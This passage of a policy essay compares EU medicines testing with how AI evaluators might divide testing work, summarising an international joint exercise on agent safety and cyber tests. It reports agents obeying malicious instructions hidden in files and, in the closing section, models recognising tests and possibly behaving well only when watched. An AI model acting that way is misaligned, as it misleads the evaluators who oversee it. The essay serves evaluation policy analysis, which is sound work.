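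The clearest response since then has been training. In December 2025, Milne was still recommending the network's courses on cell-based assays and visits to laboratories that already run a method. But courses like the one in Lisbon that year are small, and training alone does not equip a laboratory. EDQM has not published a newer count than the 2020 figure of seven laboratories, so outsiders cannot tell how much capacity has grown.

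Rose and colleagues explain that growth is likely to be slow because some laboratories may be unable to afford the investment, and funding alone would not solve the technical problems. NIBSC often has to check each new supply of serum, antibodies and cells before using it in a test, and a combination that works well for one vaccine may not suit another. Rose and colleagues suggest developing tests that work for several types of product, so that more laboratories could afford them. Until such tests exist, they say, it may be useful for one laboratory to recognise another's results, as happened under the arrangement the UK had just left.

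## Whether AI evaluators with few staff could divide the work

Governments that want to test AI systems have much the same problem as a small state that wants to test medicines. There are several kinds of test, each needs its own specialists, and few public bodies can hire them all. Someone who can judge whether a model can break into a computer network probably can't judge whether its advice would help a person grow a dangerous virus.

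AI evaluators are public bodies that test AI systems or enforce rules on them. AI safety and security institutes mainly study the most capable models. Market surveillance authorities enforce the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose detailed requirements apply mostly to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. The European Commission's AI Office does some of both.

### Staff and money

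Most of the testing falls into five fields: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, the behaviour of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), performance in different languages, and safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests).

Comparable staff figures for the evaluators do not appear to be public, but there are signs that specialists are scarce. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest test the institutes had run together. It lists 70 contributors from nine institutes and government offices, an average of about eight each, and some of them presumably had other work as well.

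Pay is one reason AI evaluators have few staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn $1 million or more.

The Commission also buys outside expertise. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* reports a €9 million tender for technical support in assessing systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable general-purpose models might cause. Much of the practical skill may end up with the contractor, as with the UK's contract for chemical tests of medicines.

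The AI Act requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but most states missed the August 2025 deadline for setting up these authorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026). *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study from just before the deadline, found that the draft plans tended to split market surveillance among several bodies. This leaves each body with fewer of the already scarce specialists.

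France is pooling technical expertise and tools at two national agencies, one for digital regulation and one for cybersecurity, which support its other authorities (Technology's Legal Edge). Cyprus similarly tests medicines, food and toys in one state laboratory. A small state can copy the French arrangement, but it may not have specialists in all five fields to pool.

### What the EU provides

Several EU arrangements could spare a small authority from testing everything itself, although only some of them exist yet.

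| Arrangement | What a national authority could get | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Advice from three experts | Members appointed in June |
| Union AI testing support structures | Tests, methods and training | Apparently none designated |
| Supervision by the AI Office alone | No need to supervise certain systems | In law since July |
| Secure testing platform | A safe place to try AI in cyber defence | Due by the end of the year |
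| EU evaluation capacity | Independent tests of general-purpose models | Planned for 2027 |

The panel has 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to be independent of AI companies and limits each country in the European Economic Area to three nationals on the panel. Each country normally has at least one.

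An authority that wants help must send a request to the AI Office and show that the request is necessary and proportionate. The office has two weeks after receiving a complete request to decide, taking into account the panel's capacity and the need to give every state access. If it agrees, the Commission assigns a rapporteur and two contributors.

At three experts per request, the panel could handle 20 requests at once if the experts had no other work and all had the right skills. If each of the 27 member states sent one request at the same time, seven would have to wait. The experts serve in a personal capacity and can't delegate, so an authority gets the judgement of three people without a test team to support them. The authority may also have to pay a fee. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets any fee at the rate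 the Commission pays.

The testing support structures would be closer to the specialised centres of the medicines network. The European Commission must designate one or more of them under the AI Act, whose text appears on the *Article 84* page of the Commission's online guide ("shall designate"). The July amendment did not change that article. EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* says the structures are supposed to advise authorities, develop test techniques and test products on request, working only for public bodies.

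In 2024 the Commission offered €1.5 million for a two-year pilot to prepare for Union AI testing facilities. The pilot was to try out a testing approach on some AI systems and train authorities' staff. It was also to produce validated procedures and tools for a full-scale facility, according to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*. If one person costs €125,000 a year, an invented figure, the budget would pay for six people for the two years, which is enough to write the procedures but hardly enough to test products for 27 countries.

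The July amendment removes the need for states to share work on some systems by making the AI Office solely responsible for them. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as AI in medical devices, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises an AI company throughout the EU if it sells a recruitment tool that runs on its own model, but a national authority supervises a small Danish firm that builds a similar tool on somebody else's model.

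An authority that suspects a breach in a system supervised by the AI Office can ask the office to investigate. The office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The office can ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, or borrow that authority's experts if the authority agrees. A small authority with one very good specialist could therefore contribute to cases for the whole EU, much as Malta contributes to EU medicines work by assessing medicines.

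Some of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises will need an outside check before sale, and the Commission has to assign these checks to notified bodies, which are organisations approved by states to assess products. The company pays the notified body directly, which creates the same financial pressure as a fee for batch release. The Commission can withdraw the work at once from a body that does it badly, but the amendment does not require a replacement to be ready.

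The remaining two arrangements come from the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The planned EU evaluation capacity would test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and check whether companies' protective measures work. The Commission wants it because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The secure platform would let authorities and operators of critical infrastructure try out AI for tasks such as finding software flaws, but they would have to bring their own model access and tools and pay their own costs. An authority without specialists would therefore gain little from it.

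### What happened when institutes tested together

The best evidence on dividing AI tests between countries comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became its coordinator after the name changed.

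The network's second joint exercise examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, tested agents and came closer to a division of labour.

| Participant | Main contributions |
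|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the work on data leaks and fraud, and ran those tests |
| United Kingdom | Led the cybersecurity work and ran tests |
| EU AI Office | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Australia | Ran cybersecurity tests and checked the English judgements |
| Canada | Judged the Farsi results and analysed cybersecurity results |
| France | Supplied tasks, judged the French results and tried out other judging instructions |
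| Japan | Judged the Japanese results and checked the English judgements |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks and analysed cybersecurity results |
| South Korea | Judged the Korean results, tried out other models and settings, and analysed cybersecurity results |

The US was not among the participants, although the cybersecurity teams used software from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

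For the tests on leaks and fraud, the institutes translated 156 English tasks into eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless but the agent could handle it badly, for instance by posting a file of tweets when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated. Singapore ran the tasks on a large closed model (Model A) and a smaller one that anyone can download (Model B). Two other models then judged each attempt, and people judged it separately.

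Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. An agent could fail a task by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use a tool. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a pass rate near 50% by about eight percentage points either way, so some of the gaps between languages may not reflect real differences.

The judgements varied as well. The better of the two judging models differed from the human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case, the judging models classed a request for the agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators marked doubtful cases as impossible to assess, while others forced them into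 a pass or a fail.

Even the summary figures differ slightly. France's chapter gives Model A's pass rate in English as 60%, and Canada's gives it as 57.1%. The gap could arise if one team left out eight of the 156 tasks as impossible to assess and the other counted them as fails. Auditors would object if a control laboratory reported the strength of a tablet in this way.

The Canadian team's analysis of Farsi shows why local knowledge is useful. The agents were less likely to carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a file in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that this was because the agents were worse at following instructions and using tools in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as they improve. An evaluator that saw only the pass rates could easily have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

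In the cybersecurity tests, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two downloadable models (E and F) 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, but Model E did worse at a higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random. The report's closing list of findings wrongly attributes this decline to Model F, so a reader who relied on the list would adjust the wrong model.

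Some failures came from the tests rather than the models. On the easier collection of puzzles, technical faults in the test environment appeared in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four failures in ten attempts. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 puzzles in that collection. The main results on leaks and fraud come from one attempt per task, so a second run might well have given different verdicts on some tasks.

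The exercise is good evidence that institutes can share the work of a large test, but weak evidence that they can rely on one another's results, because no government had to base a decision on them. The participants said their main aim was to improve methods. The report compares models and settings and does not appear to score the institutes against one another, so the exercise wasn't a proficiency test.

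Singapore and South Korea have since studied data leaks in more realistic tasks. One reason they give for continuing the work is that automated and human judgements were inconsistent with each other (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). Two institutes can probably resolve such inconsistencies faster than nine, and the others can adopt the result.

### National, central or specialised testing

EU law allows specialisation in AI testing but does not assign fields to particular countries. Article 84 lets the Commission designate more than one testing support structure, so it could choose one for biometric systems and another for agents. The July amendment also introduces codes that specify which products, biometric uses and underlying technologies each notified body may assess. The medicines network has no public register of this kind for human vaccines and blood products.

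The usual argument for full capacity at home is that it gives a state control. In its action plan, the Commission calls access to advanced AI a matter of "technological sovereignty" and says that some of the expertise in testing models urgently needs to be inside the EU. The Commission is arguing for the EU as a whole, but a single state could make the same argument. If Finland relied on a British institute for cyber tests, a budget cut in London could leave it with none, as the Danish closure did for radiopharmaceuticals.

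If every country tried to build its own team in every field, though, they would struggle to hire, because they would compete for the same few people with salaries that are already too low. A national team also can't test a model if its foreign developer won't give it access, which may be a bigger obstacle for a small state than the lack of a laboratory.

Supporters of a central body emphasise consistency. The July amendment explains the AI Office's larger role as a way to increase "coherence, clarity and effectiveness", because the Commission already supervises the general-purpose models on which these systems run. The argument is strong when a product is the same in every country, and it resembles the reasoning behind central authorisation of medicines. One body can also build up more experience than 27 separate bodies can.

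But the AI Office has trouble hiring, and if it fell behind, no other body could take over the systems it alone supervises. It can also decline a state's request. A problem that matters a great deal in Estonia, such as poor safeguards in Estonian, might never become a priority for the Office.

Specialised centres would need fewer experts than full capacity in every country and, unlike a single central body, would give each field a backup. They would be more complicated to run than either arrangement because every evaluator would depend on several others. Their success would depend mostly on whether the evaluators can trust and use one another's results.

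### Eight evaluators and five fields

Suppose eight evaluators agree to cover the five fields with two centres in each. The staff numbers here are invented. Testing in one field takes a team of four. An evaluator that relies on others in a field needs half a post to follow their work, and each evaluator needs one coordinator.

| Evaluator | Tests for everyone | Relies on others for | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
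| A | Cyber, biology and chemistry | Agents (B, D), languages (E, F), safeguards (C, G) | 10.5 |
| B | Cyber, agents | Biology and chemistry (A, C), languages (E, F), safeguards (C, G) | 10.5 |
| C | Biology and chemistry, safeguards | Cyber (A, B), agents (B, D), languages (E, F) | 10.5 |
| D | Agents | Cyber (A, B), biology and chemistry (A, C), languages (E, F), safeguards (C, G) | 7 |
| E and F | Languages | Cyber (A, B), biology and chemistry (A, C), agents (B, D), safeguards (C, G) | 7 each |
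| G | Safeguards | Cyber (A, B), biology and chemistry (A, C), agents (B, D), languages (E, F) | 7 |
| H | Nothing | All five fields | 3.5 |

Evaluators that divide the work would need 63 people in total, compared with 160 if each had its own team in every field. Half a post may be too little to follow a fast-changing field, but even with two posts for each field an evaluator doesn't test, the total would be 108.

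Evaluator H is in Malta's position. Suppose its government wants to use an agent to answer questions about benefits. H asks B to test whether the agent leaks personal data and E to test how well it works in the national language. H still has to arrange access to the agent, explain which disclosures its own law allows, and supply people who speak the language. When the results arrive, H must decide for itself whether a leak in one conversation out of 500 is acceptable.

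Languages fit this scheme least well. Two centres can maintain the translation guidelines and tools, but they won't have native speakers for eight countries. In the network's exercise, the institutes supplied speakers of their own languages. Translated tools sometimes stopped working because a name had changed in the task but not in the code. Every evaluator would probably need more than half a post for this field.

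If centre A closed, cyber and biology would each have one centre left. Centre B would have to do all the cyber tests while still running its tests of agents. Advance notice of a closure and spare capacity would therefore matter as much in AI evaluation as they do in medicines testing.

AI testing is easier to share than medicines testing in one respect. Transferring a test method for a new vaccine to another laboratory is slow, whereas much of an AI test is software that another evaluator can download. D could start running B's tests within days if it had the computing power and access to the model.

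Shared software also spreads mistakes. If A and B both use the puzzle with the wrong file name, both will underestimate what a model can do, and their agreement will give false reassurance. The medicines laboratories had a similar shared dependence in 2009, when they all needed the same influenza reagent. A second centre adds more protection if it writes some of its own tasks, though that takes more staff than copying A's.

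### Conditions that the medicines network meets

A control laboratory tests a tablet against limits in the marketing authorisation, but AI evaluators often have no such limits. If a model passes 46% of a set of safety tasks, no rule determines whether that is enough, or whether 90% or 99.9% would be. Technical standards should eventually fill part of this gap for high-risk systems in the EU. They are late, which is one reason the July amendment postponed the main requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until the standards are ready, centres could at least agree before each test on what counts as a pass, as Seah and colleagues recommend.

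Medicines laboratories can test samples from the same batch, and two AI evaluators can do the equivalent with a downloadable model by using identical files and settings. With a closed model, they depend on the company to keep the same version available. The product that people use may also include tools, instructions and filters that the company can change overnight. A test result for an AI system may therefore apply only until the next update, unlike a vaccine batch certificate, which stays relevant until the batch runs out.

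The tests also become outdated. In its action plan, the Commission cites UK institute research which found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided has been doubling over months rather than years. A specialised centre would have to keep writing harder tasks, so it would have higher fixed costs than a laboratory running a settled method. That strengthens the case for sharing the work, because eight evaluators would otherwise each have to rewrite their tests.

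Evaluators could check whether their results are comparable by copying the medicines network's proficiency tests and giving every team the same model and tasks. Some attempts could contain known flaws, to show which teams notice them. Judging by the third exercise, teams would probably disagree a fair amount in the first round, especially over borderline cases, and it would be useful to know this before any state relied on a foreign result.

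Access is a more serious problem. A European medicines authority can require a company to hand over samples. An AI company often decides who may use an advanced model before its general release, and its criteria may be unclear. European governments worried about this for months after Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April 2026, and temporary US export controls added to the concern, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. If the company gives a model only to A, A becomes the centre for every field, whether or not it has the best testers.

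EU law partly solves the problem of access. The AI Office can order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises, and it can appoint experts from national authorities to help. A specialist in Finland could then work through the AI Office to test a system that Finland could not obtain alone. The Commission is also preparing guidance on how companies should grant access to models with advanced cyber abilities, but following it will be voluntary. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that no new legislation will accompany the EU's cyber plan.

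Members of the medicines network must also accept each other's results, at least for batch release. AI evaluators have no general duty of this kind. The EU's AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, only advises and coordinates (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A decision by the AI Office can cover the whole EU, but only for systems within its powers. Outside the EU, the international network works on methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, writes that CAISI will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. That is normal for a national body, but it makes a binding promise to accept foreign results seem unlikely soon.

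Unlike a medicine, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. In the network's English tasks, Model A showed signs of this at least twice and Model B at least five times. One agent that had to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number went ahead, but described the task as an exercise and advised responsible use of such simulations. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would be more dangerous, because the evaluator would pass it.

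Seah and colleagues attribute much of this awareness of being tested to unrealistic tools and recommend making them more like real ones. In some cases, though, the tools did not seem to have revealed the test. Two centres that used the same simulated tools would probably both be misled, so it would be safer for each to build its own. If a model then behaved well at one centre and badly at the other, the evaluators would know that they could not trust either pass rate without further checks.
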